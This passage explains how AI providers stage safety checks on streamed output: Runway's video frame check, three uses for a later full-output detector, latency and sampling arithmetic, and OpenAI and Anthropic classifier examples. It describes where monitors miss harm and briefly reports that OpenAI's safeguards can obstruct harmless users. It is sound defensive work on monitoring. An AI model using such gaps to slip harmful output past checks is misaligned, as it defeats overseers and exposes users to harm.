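The frame check uses a model with about 25 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active at a time, and takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the prompt check blocked the most problematic content, but borderline prompts, which are more likely to pass it, sometimes produced brief glimpses of prohibited images before the stream stopped. McDowell puts this exposure at less than half a second in one place and less than a second in another. The exposure includes the wait until the system samples the stream as well as the time for the check. These are the company's own figures from before the launch, and they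 do not include the share of harmful videos missed or of harmless ones halted.

### Three uses for a later complete check

Runway's last check runs after the user has watched the video, but it can still protect other people. This is one of three uses for a complete check that follows an early one.

| Use | Answers it has to read | Can it prevent exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm an early alarm | Those that the early detector flagged | Yes, for text that the service holds back until the verdict |
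| Catch what the early detector missed | Every answer that the early detector cleared and the service will store or share | Not for a user who has already read it, but for later readers |
| Supply labels for retraining | A sample of flagged and cleared answers | Not for these answers, only for future ones |

The service confirms an alarm by pausing the display while the model finishes the answer out of the user's sight. A full-output detector then reads the complete answer, and the service either releases the rest or discards it. Suppose the alarm comes at token 60 of a 200-token answer and the model writes 20 tokens per second. The user waits seven seconds for the remaining 140 tokens, plus the time for the check. If the early detector flags 5% of answers and this delay is typical, the average wait is about a third of a second, and 95% of users do not wait. Holding back every 200-token answer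 until the end would make each user wait ten seconds.

This arrangement can avoid blocking a harmless answer whose ending explains an alarming passage. The pause hides only the text that comes after it, so the user may already have seen harmful text before the alarm. If the service keeps streaming while it waits for the complete check, the user can also see harmful text generated after the alarm.

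To catch harm that the early detector missed, the second detector has to read the answers that the early one cleared. It therefore runs on nearly every answer, at c₂ each, and the provider loses the saving of a cascade. In the example from the previous section, the prefix-only detector missed 20 of 100 unsafe answers, and the full-output detector caught 15 of those. If the service shows text immediately, 15 users have already seen the unsafe text, but the service can still keep it out of saved histories and shared links. To run fewer checks, it could wait until a user asks to save or share an answer. To protect the first reader too, the service has to hold each answer until the final check is done.

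Some harm is visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations and can stop unsafe answers during generation, scans that block unsafe outputs in real time, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Such a pattern can appear only after the user has read most of the answers, so this last layer can limit further misuse but cannot take back the earlier answers. The company also says that its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it does not show how much of the blocked activity was really harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a prompt on a less capable model.

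The third use is to improve the early detector for later answers. Anthropic did something similar when it trained the probe to reproduce a larger classifier's probability of harm for each training exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found that the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well, so the stronger labeller helped little in that case. It may help more with live traffic, which arrives without labels.

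A provider that labels only the answers its early detector sends on for a complete check would never learn about the harm that detector missed. It also needs to label a large random sample of the answers the detector cleared. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 answers are harmful, and the early detector clears ten of them along with most of the safe ones. About one in 10,000 cleared answers is then harmful, so a complete check of 10,000 cleared answers would find about one missed case.
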